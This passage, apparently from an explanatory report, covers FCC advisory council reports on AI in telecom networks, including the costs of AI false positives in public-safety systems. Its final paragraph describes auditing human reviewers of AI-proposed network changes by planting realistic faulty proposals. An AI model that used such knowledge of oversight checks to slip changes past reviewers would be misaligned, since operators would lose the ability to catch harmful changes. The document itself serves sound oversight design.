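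The council approved the first report in June 2025, according to Communications Daily's *Carr* (2025). It deals mainly with attackers, but also stresses testing and validating what AI systems produce. Vijay Gurbani, a co-chair of the working group, said that AI models are probabilistic, so they will sometimes be wrong, and that companies have to ask "what is the cost of the false positive or the false negative". In a public-safety network, wrongly blocking a police radio channel could lead to deaths, while a delay in approving an energy-saving change only wastes some power. An operator could reasonably require approval for the first kind of change and not for the second.

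The FCC (2026) scheduled a vote on the public-safety report for the council's final meeting on 24 March 2026, along with a report on 6G. According to Broadband Breakfast's *6G Could Introduce New Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities, Report Finds* (2026), the 6G report warns that greater reliance on software, AI and cloud systems could bring reliability risks as well as security risks. *Wireless Roundup* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, lists six topics for the next council, including how to reduce the common causes of "sunny day" outages, which happen without a storm or other disaster. None of the six mentions AI, but the council could consider failures of automated control under that topic.

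An operator can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by occasionally giving them a proposal with a known fault and blocking it from reaching the network even if they approve it. If engineers approve half of these proposals, review stops only about half of the harmful changes, and the operator should rely more on caps and automatic checks. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, because engineers could learn to spot obvious fakes and still approve a plausible repair to the wrong router.
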